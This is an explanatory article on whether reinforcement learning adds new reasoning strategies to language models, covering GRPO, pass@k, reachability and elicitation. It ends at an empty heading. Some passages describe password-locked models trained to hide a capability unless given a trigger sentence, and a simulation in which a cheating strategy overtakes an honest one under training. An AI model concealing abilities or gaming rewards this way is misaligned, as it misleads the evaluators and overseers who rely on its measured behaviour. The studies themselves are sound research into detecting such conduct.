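# Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new strategies, and why its effects are hard to inspect

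## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it make attempts, giving each a numerical reward, and shifting the system towards whatever earned more. Developers of large language models now use it heavily to improve mathematics, programming and long tasks with software tools. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), the slides for a Cornell lecture, reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training (everything after the first, text-predicting phase, including RL) rises from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026. The figures for the later quarters are projections by outsiders. An executive at the data supplier Scale AI described the same shift in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz,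 2026), saying that more than half of the company's training work involves RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months before.

Researchers largely agree that RL training raises scores, but they disagree about where the gains come from. RL might give a model strategies that it could not have produced before, or it might only make the model use its existing strategies more often. A strategy here means a reusable procedure for solving a class of problems, not a single answer or one wording of a solution.

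Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In RL, a policy is anything that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a situation, so a language model is a policy, where the situation is the question and the action is the answer. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt, including any working the model writes out. Because the sampling is random, the same policy produces different rollouts for the same question, some right and some wrong, and RL depends on that variation.

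### What comes before the reinforcement learning

A base model has learned only to predict text. The most important example here is DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), these tokens came from ordinary web pages and e-books. When given a question, a base model continues the text, and whether the continuation answers the question is partly luck.

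The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on pairs of questions and finished answers, raising the probability of each answer token by token. The answers may be written by people or, in distillation, by another model, usually a stronger one. When distillation is used for reasoning models, the answers are long worked solutions. An RL run can begin from a base model or from one that has already been through SFT or distillation. The starting model is the checkpoint (saved copy of the model's weights) from which the run begins.

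*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expresses SFT and several RL methods as versions of one formula. Each method calculates how the weights would have to change to make a text more likely, then multiplies that change by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed collection and the coefficient is always 1. In RL, the model has just written the text itself, and the coefficient can be positive or negative depending on the reward.

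So SFT can show a model a solution that it would never have written, while RL can only reinforce what the policy sampled. This limit doesn't prove that RL cannot add anything, because the policy changes during training, and rollouts at step 5,000 come from a different distribution than rollouts at step one. Shao and colleagues saw the effect of this change in a small experiment. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers sampled from the original model, and another on correct answers sampled from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later.

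### One training step

The dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from automatically checking whether the model's final answer matches a known one or whether its program passes tests. A competition problem that Guo and colleagues print among their training examples can illustrate one training step. Positive numbers a₁ to aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. For which n is Sₙ a whole number?

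One way to solve the problem is to treat each square root as the longest side of a right-angled triangle. Laid end to end, these sides form a path that runs 17 units across and n² units up. The shortest such path is a straight line of length √(n⁴ + 289), which is a whole number only when n is 12. A solver can also reach the same expression with calculus, without the triangles.

The step begins when the current policy samples a group of rollouts for the problem, say eight. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used that number in their own training runs in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Suppose two of the eight end in 12, the reference answer. A program called the verifier compares each final answer with the reference and returns a reward of 1 for those two and 0 for the other six.

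Next comes the advantage, a number for how much better or worse a rollout did than the policy's usual standard on that problem. The most common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

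In the example, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If six of the eight rollouts had succeeded, each correct one would have got only +0.58, because success would have been more common.

The last part of the step changes the weights to raise the probability of the two correct rollouts and lower that of the six wrong ones, each in proportion to its advantage. Two mechanisms limit the change. Clipping removes the incentive to push a probability further once it has moved by more than a set ratio within the step, and an optional penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself. The penalty can be quite weak. In the run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by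 RL directly on DeepSeek-V3-Base, Guo and colleagues replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps. That run sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step and lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

GRPO was designed to reduce the memory and computation that training requires. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network of about the same size as the policy to predict the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward. Shao and colleagues still took their rewards from a learned scoring model. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues used fixed rules, one for the correct answer and one for the required layout, because a policy under long training tends to find poor outputs that a learned scoring model rates highly. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still uses the same advantage formula, with a rule-based verifier.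 *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) adds the condition that a group must contain at least one correct and one incorrect rollout, since otherwise there is nothing to compare.

The reward in this procedure carries very little information. The verifier in the example checks only for the number 12, so a rollout that reaches 12 earns a reward of 1 whether it uses the triangles, uses calculus or makes two errors that cancel out. If the only reward comes at the end, every token in the rollout also receives the same advantage, including those in a false start and those in the decisive insight that follows.

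### What a higher score can mean

Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. At least three different changes could explain this gain.

The model might know more. In the example, it might have learned that the first n odd numbers add up to n². It might have better procedures, such as treating sums of square roots as lengths or checking a result before giving it. Or it might more reliably use procedures it already had, so that an approach that used to appear in two out of eight attempts now appears in seven.

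New knowledge is the least likely of these to account for much. Guo and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, barely changed, from 87.1 for the base model to 88.8 for R1-Zero. Scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 20.1 to 30.3, but the training rewarded the model for mathematics, code and logic, which is unlikely to teach it many new facts. Written-out reasoning probably helps the model retrieve facts it had already stored, and some of the gap may reflect the base model's difficulty in handling questions.

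It is much harder to tell whether a model has learned better procedures or is using old ones more reliably, and the two camps disagree about this. The first camp makes the sharpening claim, which is that RL raises the probability of outputs the starting model could already produce and adds no new ones. Yue and colleagues make this claim about RLVR as currently practised. They write that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model", and that RL improves how efficiently a model samples correct paths. They don't claim that RL must always work this way, and they call for more scale, better exploration and training over many turns of interaction to get past the limit.

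The opposing position is the expansion claim, that RL brings within practical reach problems or strategies that the starting model did not reach with the same number of attempts. Guo and colleagues write that, given the right incentives, the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". They skipped SFT because they hypothesized that human examples of reasoning would restrict what the model explored. But they also give an explanation consistent with the sharpening claim. They write that DeepSeek-V3-Base had seen a great deal of worked reasoning in its training text and could therefore generate plausible candidate solutions, from which RL picks out and strengthens the good ones.

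If the sharpening claim is right, and RL only makes a model's existing strategies more likely, forecasters can estimate what an RL run will yield by sampling the starting model many times. Evaluators can check for dangerous capabilities the same way before the run begins. If the expansion claim is right, and RL also adds new strategies, finding no dangerous capabilities before training gives much weaker assurance about the trained model.

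### Where the dispute came from

The expectation that RL finds new strategies comes from games. Systems trained with RL learned to play Atari games and Go well on their own, in many cases above human level. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, started from random moves and used no human games, so its strategies could not have existed before training. According to Yue and colleagues, many researchers carried this expectation over to language models. The analogy is weak on whether the strategies are new, because a language model starts RL after training on a large part of what people have written, including worked solutions.

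The first sign that RL might not give models new abilities came in the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO. Shao and colleagues used RL to raise the score of a 7-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on mathematical instructions, from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They then had the models before and after RL attempt each problem many times. RL made the most common answer correct more often, but it did not improve pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. They concluded that the gain seemed to come from promoting correct answers already among the model's likely outputs, rather than from stronger fundamental abilities. They suspected that this was partly because they had used familiar training questions and a simple sampling method.

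A year later the same company made the most prominent case that reinforcement learning does produce new strategies. (Shao, Wang and Qihao Zhu, who led the 2024 work, are all core contributors to DeepSeek-R1.) Besides the AIME scores, Guo and colleagues described rollouts that grew longer over training, with more checking of earlier steps and more switching between approaches. They also highlighted an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often in its reasoning. This is thin evidence for new strategies, because a base model can already write "wait" and then reconsider, and a sharp rise in how often it does so would also be expected if the sharpening claim were true. Yue and colleagues published their challenge later in 2025, comparing pass@k across several model families and kinds of task, and most of the argument since has used their framing.

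### Before which training?

Both claims compare a model after RL with the same model before it, but the starting model is not always a plain base model and may already have been influenced by RL. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared RL-trained models with plain base models. For code and problems that include images, they started from fine-tuned models, as open projects commonly do, because RL directly on a base model is less stable for these tasks. One of their coding comparisons sets DeepCoder-14B against its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. This is a Qwen model from Alibaba, further trained by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, which had been through large-scale RL.

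If the starting model in such a pair already solves whatever the trained one solves, the second RL run added little. The strategies may still have come from DeepSeek's RL run rather than from predicting text, and reached the Qwen model through the worked solutions. Yue and colleagues find that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. A starting model can therefore already have strategies that its base model lacked.

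DeepSeek-R1's RL began from a checkpoint fine-tuned on a few thousand worked solutions, which Guo and colleagues had sampled from R1-Zero, filtered for correctness and rewritten for readability. They acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model, may also have picked up knowledge indirectly from OpenAI's models, because the web pages in its training data contained many answers those models had generated. DeepSeek says it did not add synthetic text on purpose.

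Newer recipes make it even harder to separate RL from other training. According to Lambert, several developers in 2026, including Xiaomi and DeepSeek, train a set of specialist models with RL and then distil them into a single student, which learns from how these teachers score its own rollouts. The student's last training stage is distillation, but much of what it learns there came from RL. What such a model could do "before RL" therefore depends on which checkpoint is meant. Tracing where a strategy first came from requires a checkpoint that predates the teachers' RL training as well as the student's distillation.

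## What it means for a strategy to be reachable

Specifying the starting checkpoint still leaves the sharpening claim ambiguous, because the claim concerns outputs that the starting model "could already produce", and "could" has several meanings. In the loosest sense, the claim is true of every language model and every RL run. In stricter senses, it can be true of a model given 10,000 attempts per problem but false of the same model given 100.

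### Every output is possible

A policy's support is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. If a trained model wrote a solution outside its starting model's support, RL would clearly have added something, so support looks like the obvious test. In practice it can't separate any two models. At each step a language model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities:

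$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A language model uses exponentials to compute token probabilities, and an exponential is never zero, so every token gets some probability. Every finite text does too, because its probability is a product of these positive numbers. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from this observation. The starting model and the trained model therefore have the same support, meaning the set of texts with nonzero probability, and so does a network with random weights.

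A program that picks uniformly from 100,000 tokens writes one particular 200-token solution once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts on average. Yue and colleagues accept that even this method would produce correct reasoning given an astronomical number of attempts. But they argue that base models succeed within a few hundred or a thousand attempts, which is a claim about how likely the solutions are.

Probabilities of exactly zero come from the sampling program. Under top-p sampling, the program keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Yue and colleagues set p to 0.95. Suppose the triangle solution to the square-root problem has to open with a token that has a probability of 2%, while another token has 97%. The program keeps only the 97% token, so no number of attempts will produce that opening. Raising p to 0.99 would make it possible again without any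 training. Any statement about what a model can reach therefore has to specify the sampling settings.

### Thresholds and budgets

Wu and colleagues replace exact support with a threshold. For a given model, sampling procedure and verifier, let s be the probability that one sampled response to a question passes the verifier. A question is accessible at threshold ε if s is greater than ε. Because s adds up the probabilities of all correct responses, a question can be accessible through one common solution or through many rare ones.

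Nobody can calculate s exactly, because that would mean checking every possible response. Researchers instead sample n responses and count the question as solved if at least one passes. Wu and colleagues do this with both models, using the same questions, settings and n. They count a question as expansion if only the trained model solved it, and as shrinkage if only the starting model did. Comparing the models question by question reveals changes that don't show up in the average score, which stays the same if a model loses ten questions and gains ten others.

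Whether n attempts are enough depends on s. One attempt fails with probability 1 − s, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. For a single problem, then,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - s)^k$$

With s = 0.001, the model solves the problem about 23% of the time at k = 256, about 64% of the time at k = 1,024, and almost always at k = 8,192. (A blind guess on an AIME problem, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, has the same success rate of one in a thousand.)

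To estimate pass@k, a researcher could make exactly k attempts at each problem and record whether any succeeded, but the results would be noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, found a better way. They drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and calculated

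$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples from the n that contain no correct sample. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share that contain at least one correct sample.

Chen and colleagues show that substituting c/n for s in the earlier formula gives a biased estimate. One of their example problems, unscrambling a string's letters, had a success rate of 0.005 per sample, so its true pass@100 is about 39%. Over many repeats of the 200-sample experiment, the substitution would give an average of about 33%, while the proper estimator would average 39%. The substitution's average is too low because the curve of pass@k flattens as s rises, so batches with more successes than expected raise the average by less than batches with fewer successes lower it.

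A result of no successes needs the most care, because s may still be above zero. If n attempts all fail, the upper limit on s at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. At that value of s, n straight failures would have a 5% chance of occurring. After 256 failures, s could still be as high as 1.2%. After 8,192 failures, Wu and colleagues calculate a limit of about 3.7 in 10,000, or one success in 2,700 attempts. RL runs can include many more attempts. A behaviour that appeared once in every 2,700 of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would have appeared nearly 2,000 times and earned a reward whenever it led to a correct answer.

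Random variation also creates apparent expansion and shrinkage. If a question has s = 0.0001 both before and after training, each model has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts. About half the time, exactly one of the two models will solve it, and the question will count as a gain or a loss although nothing has changed. Wu and colleagues list this variability among their study's limitations. But such gains and losses are equally likely, so a large imbalance between expansion and shrinkage is better evidence of a real change than either count alone.

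### Two hundred decisions

A model can be good at every part of a strategy and still almost never complete it. Suppose a solution requires 200 decisions in a row, the starting model gets each one right with probability 0.95, and any mistake ruins the attempt. If the decisions are independent, the model succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 3.5 times in 100,000 attempts. If RL raises the probability for each decision to 0.99, it succeeds about 13% of the time, nearly 4,000 times as often.

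People who agree on all of these probabilities can still disagree about whether this is sharpening or expansion, partly because the answer depends on the number of attempts allowed. At 256 attempts, the starting model has less than a 1% chance of solving the problem and the trained model is practically certain to, which looks like expansion. The starting model's chance rises to 25% at 8,192 attempts and 97% at 100,000, where the training looks like sharpening. Someone who examined only the individual decisions would also call it sharpening, because the starting model already made the right choice 19 times out of 20.

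Wu and colleagues found a real case of this on a set of dice problems, which they gave to a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after a long RL run. After 1,024 attempts, the starting model had solved 48% of the problems and the trained model had solved all of them. After 8,192 attempts, both had solved them all. About half the problems therefore count as expansion at 1,024 attempts but not at 8,192.

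How many attempts to allow depends on the purpose. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities might reasonably use thousands, while an ordinary user makes one or two. Pass@k also assumes a way to pick out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem from a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct functions. At least one sample worked for 77.5% of problems, but choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%. Without a verifier, a strategy that is reachable only with many attempts may be of little use.

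Sampling settings can have as large an effect as training. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax, so a value below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose each of the 200 decisions is a choice between two tokens, and the right one has a 95% probability at temperature 1. At 0.6, the temperature Yue and colleagues used, that probability rises to about 99.3%, and the whole solution succeeds about 23% of the time. This is a higher success rate than the RL run achieved in the example, with no change to the weights. Lowering the temperature helps only if the right token is already the more likely one. If its probability is 5%, the same change reduces it to 0.7%.

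When a model is allowed many attempts, higher temperatures tend to work better because they make the attempts more varied. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts.

In real reasoning, unlike in the 200-decision example, a mistake need not ruin the solution, because the model can notice it and go back. If the model caught and repaired half of its mistakes, the effective success rate per decision would rise from 0.95 to 0.975, and the whole solution would succeed about 180 times as often. Even a modest habit of checking could bring a problem within reach of an ordinary budget. It is debatable whether that habit counts as a new strategy, particularly if the starting model already checked its work sometimes.

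### Reaching an answer and reaching a strategy

The dispute is about strategies, but all the measures above concern answers. Suppose the starting model solves the square-root problem with calculus in 20% of its rollouts and with triangles in 0.01%. After RL, it uses triangles in most rollouts. Pass@256 is nearly 100% before and after RL, so the problem doesn't count as expansion, even though a very rare method has become the model's usual one.

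The opposite error is also possible. The trained model might solve a problem that the starting model never solved, just by making fewer mistakes in the same calculus. This would count as expansion even though the model had learned no new strategy.

The definition of reachability extends easily to strategies if we measure the chance that a rollout is correct and uses a particular strategy, rather than only the chance that it is correct. A single lucky rollout would not be enough, because a strategy is a reusable procedure, so this chance should pass the threshold on a fair share of the problems the strategy suits.

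Reachability is hard to measure because a verifier compares only final answers. Someone has to read the rollouts and decide whether two solutions use the same procedure, and researchers have no agreed rule for doing so. For example, it is unclear whether a solution using triangles and one using calculus count as different strategies if both lead to the same expression. Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning by hand, but they were checking that it was valid, to rule out guesses. Valid reasoning in both models could still follow different methods, so the number of solved problems is an imperfect substitute for the number of strategies.

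### Reaching an ability without more sampling

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. This can be done by drawing more samples, changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or training it lightly. "Reachable" has a different meaning for each method. It has another for a full RL run, which can lead to strategies that the starting model almost never samples.

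Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, propose that a model possesses a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. To test whether a model can translate single words from French, a researcher may ask it to act as a professional translator but may not paste in a French-English dictionary. This sense of reachable can differ a good deal from the sampling sense. Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of their prompts to keep the comparison between models fair, and as a result their base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses. They might have solved more problems with better prompts.

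Steering changes a network's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) raised scores on a multiple-choice exam by between one and seven percentage points by amplifying selected neurons. A small extra network, trained with a version of GRPO, set how much to amplify each neuron, so steering can itself depend on RL.

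Light fine-tuning changes the weights, but only slightly or with very little data. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap it measured. The boundary between light fine-tuning and prompting isn't sharp. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* counts training a soft prompt, a set of learned numbers that takes the place of prompt text, as fine-tuning.

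A full RL run is the broadest of these routes and the least useful for testing the sharpening claim. Anything a model does after RL was reachable from its starting model by RL, so if "could already produce" included everything RL can reach, the claim would be true by definition. This sense of "reachable" is more useful for forecasting whether a particular run, with its own reward and number of rollouts, is likely to arrive at a given strategy.

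### Abilities that sampling misses

Greenblatt and colleagues studied what happens when a model has an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Few natural cases were known, so they built artificial ones. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write good solutions when the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" appeared before and after the problem. When the sentence was missing or different, they trained the model to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. They called the result a password-locked model and tried to recover its ability without the password.

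Fine-tuning on a single good solution often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long written answer, such as programming and competition mathematics. A multiple-choice exam required a few hundred examples. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. One solution is far too little to teach a model to program, so the training must have recovered an ability the model already had.

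Greenblatt and colleagues also tried simple forms of RL, rewarding correct answers without showing the model any good ones. This recovered most of the performance on programming, where the locked model's imitation of Pythia-1B was right often enough for RL to reinforce correct answers. It worked less well on mathematics, where Pythia-1B is very weak. In a harder version, the locked model responded to every problem with tokens drawn from one fixed random distribution. A few demonstrations still unlocked the model, but RL generally failed. One RL run rose above chance, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. Light fine-tuning can therefore reach abilities that RL does not, because RL depends on the model's own samples.

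These experiments don't directly test large sampling budgets, because Greenblatt and colleagues scored only one answer per problem, produced by always taking the most likely token. Thousands of attempts might well have revealed some of the programming ability hidden behind the imitation of Pythia-1B. They would not have helped with the random-token lock, since random tokens almost never form a working program. A model can therefore fail in any practical number of attempts and still succeed after training on one demonstration.

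It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary models. A password lock is a simple rule that researchers added on purpose, and they also trained the hidden behaviour to be strong, which probably made it easier to recover. In a small toy setting, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, later developed another way to build models with password-protected abilities and used these models to compare elicitation methods.

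### Eliciting or teaching

Before training, a model with a hidden ability may fail every attempt, just as a model without the ability would. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing the two by how much information a model has to absorb from its training data before it succeeds.

Their measure treats prediction as compression. If a model gives probability p to the correct label of an example, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to transmit that label. Donoway and colleagues add up this cost over n training examples, taking each one just before the model learns from it. They then subtract what n new examples would cost the finished model. The difference is the excess description length:

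$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on label yᵢ for question xᵢ under θᵢ₋₁, the model's weights just before that example, and L_test is the average loss per new example under the final weights θ*.

Two models might both start by guessing at yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and both end at 0.1 bits after 5,000 examples. One stays at 1 bit for ten examples and then drops to its final level, so its excess loss above that level adds up to 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The other improves steadily over all 5,000 examples, with an average excess of 0.45 bits per example, for a total of 2,250 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model probably had the ability already and the second had to learn it. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, where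 a few bits from a single example can often produce much of a model's best performance if the ability was already present.

On this view, a problem can count as expansion under Wu and colleagues' definition even though RL taught the model nothing new. If the starting model failed all 8,192 attempts because its ability was hidden, RL may have made the problem solvable within that many attempts only by eliciting that ability. Excess description length can't yet settle such cases for RLVR, because Donoway and colleagues define it for supervised training, where every example comes with a correct label. The measure also depends on the training method, so an ability that is easy to reach with demonstrations might be hard to reach with rewards.

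## How a training step moves probability between strategies

How much rewards can change a policy depends on how they move probability between the responses it already gives. The easiest case to start with is an ideal one, in which the trainer knows the reward of every possible response and can choose any policy.

### The best policy under a penalty

Take a single question, and let q(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives response y. The reward R(y) is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The optional penalty for moving away from a reference copy, here q, usually measures the distance by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/q(y)) over responses drawn from the new policy π. The trainer wants the π that maximises

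$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y q(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms of the formula for π\* and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π\*(y)/q(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

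With rewards of 0 and 1, this solution multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). A success rate of s becomes

$$s' = \frac{s\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - s + s\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000. A success rate of one in 1,000 rises to about 96%, while a rate of one in 100 million rises only to about 0.02%. Halving β to 0.05 squares the multiplier, so the one-in-100-million rate rises to 83% instead.

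The formula proves that RL of this kind cannot move probability outside the starting policy's support (the set of outputs with nonzero probability), because zero multiplied by anything is zero. This excludes nothing for a language model, whose support already contains every finite text. The formula does not establish the separate claim that RL cannot solve problems the starting model could not solve in practice. A policy's success rate can rise from 0.1% to 96% while its support stays exactly the same.

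The penalty prevents any response from becoming more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. Trainers can relax this limit by replacing the reference copy during the run, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, which lets the policy move away again from a new starting point. If every stretch of training reached its ideal solution, two stretches at β = 0.1 would have the same effect as one at 0.05.

Wu and colleagues point out that the multiplier is the same for every correct response, so the relative frequencies of correct responses don't change. Suppose again that the starting model solves the square-root problem with calculus in 20% of rollouts and with triangles in 0.01%. At β = 0.1, calculus rises to almost 100% and triangles to 0.05%, so calculus remains 2,000 times as common. They also show that pass@k cannot fall under this ideal solution, for any k. In practice, trained models do stop solving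 some problems that the starting model could solve, so real runs must depart from the ideal somewhere.

### When a group has nothing to compare

One departure is that a real trainer learns the rewards by sampling. If all the rollouts in a GRPO group fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. A group of G rollouts is informative with probability

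$$1 - (1-s)^G - s^G$$

The table compares this probability, for groups of eight, with the success rate that the ideal solution would reach at β = 0.1.

| Starting success rate | Success rate under the ideal solution | Share of groups that are informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 7.7% |
| 0.001 | 96% | 0.8% |
| 0.00001 | 18% | 0.008% |
| 0.00000001 | 0.02% | 0.000008% |

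A long run can make up for some of this. R1-Zero's training included about 333,000 groups of 16 rollouts. If every question had started at a success rate of one in 100,000 and stayed there, about 53 of those groups would have contained a success. At one in 100 million, the expected number of such groups would have been about 0.05, so the model would almost certainly have learned nothing.

Groups that are too easy are equally uninformative. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports that at the start of RL on three text datasets, covering contracts, reviews of research papers and hospital readmissions, only 19% to 29% of groups of eight were mixed, while 57% to 76% were entirely correct. Among the questions classed as hard, 44% to 65% of groups were entirely incorrect.

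The number of informative groups a run needs has to be found by experiment. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on 9 million scripted puzzle games, so they knew exactly how often the models had seen each behaviour. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The key normally works four times in five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers varied how often the training games showed a player switching to the hammer after two failures, and then applied GRPO.

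The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch, calculated from the model before RL. Across 400 runs, about 35 such groups gave a run even odds of learning to switch. With 10, one run in ten learned, and with 80, nine in ten did. The total number of attempts was a much weaker predictor. With 102,400 attempts in groups of four, nine runs out of ten learned to switch, but with the same number in groups of 256, only one out of ten did. A second success in the same group adds little, so large groups waste some of their successes.

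When the training games showed the switch in at most one decision out of 232, none of 90 runs learned to use it. RL reduced the switch's probability by between a quarter and a half, because using the key kept earning rewards. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave 20 runs at the one-in-232 level four or eight times as much training, and 15 learned it, so the earlier failures at that level did not show that RL was unable to discover the behaviour. Their models had at most 85 million parameters, and they say the figure of 35 is specific to their puzzle world and training recipe. But counting successful groups predicted the outcome better than counting attempts under all twelve changes they made to the recipe, which included other model sizes and other versions of GRPO.

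### Equal rewards, unequal growth

The ideal solution also applies only if training has converged under the penalty. Without a penalty, the updates favour whichever correct strategy was most common at the start, even when the others earn the same reward.

Suppose a policy chooses between three ways of handling a question. It uses calculus 20% of the time and triangles 1% of the time, both always correctly, and otherwise fails. Treat the choice as a softmax over three adjustable logits. To increase the average reward r̄, gradient ascent changes the logit of strategy i in proportion to

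$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where pᵢ is the strategy's probability and rᵢ its reward. The average reward is 0.21, so calculus and triangles have the same advantage, 0.79. But the calculus logit rises by 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.158, and the triangle logit by only 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.0079. After one step of size 1, calculus has gone from 20% to 25.6% and triangles from 1% to 1.1%. Calculus was 20 times as common and is now 23 times as common, which gives it a still larger share of the next update.

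If training continues in small steps, the probability of using triangles rises to about 1.3% when the policy's success rate reaches 50%. It then falls to about 0.3% at a 99% success rate, even though triangles always give the right answer. By then, calculus is nearly 370 times as common. Under the penalised ideal, the ratio would have stayed at 20 to 1, and triangles would have had a probability of 4.7% at the same success rate.

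*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result for cases where several strategies share the highest reward and at least one other strategy earns less. For any two of the highest-reward strategies, the ratio of the initially likelier one's probability to the other's increases throughout training. Every strategy with a lower reward eventually disappears. The proof assumes that the strategies stay fixed while training changes only their weights, and that training follows the exact gradient with no penalty.

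Sampling makes these shifts in probability partly random. In a 2026 LessWrong post, the AI alignment research group Geodesic simulated the same kind of policy, using small groups of samples instead of the exact gradient. Two equally rewarded strategies started with equal probabilities, but different runs came to favour different strategies, depending on the samples drawn in the first few steps. The runs differed less with larger groups and a lower learning rate.

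An early lead can outweigh a higher reward for a while. In another of Geodesic's simulations, an honest strategy works on 80% of tasks and a cheating one works on all of them. If the policy starts out honest in 20% of rollouts, cheats in 1% and fails in the rest, the average reward is 0.17. The honest logit then rises by 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.126 and the cheating logit by 0.01 × 0.83 = 0.0083, so the honest strategy's increase is about 15 times larger despite its lower reward. With exact gradients and enough steps, cheating still eventually dominates. A trained model's behavior may therefore depend on when the developers stopped the run.

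Geodesic cautions that these toy models don't prove that large language models behave this way, because real strategies overlap. A solution with triangles and one with calculus share most of their algebra, so reinforcing one may strengthen parts of the other. Still, the arithmetic suggests when a rare strategy can gain probability. Triangles are at a disadvantage on a problem that calculus already solves, since both earn the same reward and calculus starts out more likely. But if calculus fails on a problem and triangles work, every success uses triangles, and RL raises their probability. The same mechanism is one possible explanation for the loss of diversity that researchers have measured after RL.

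### What the theorems limit

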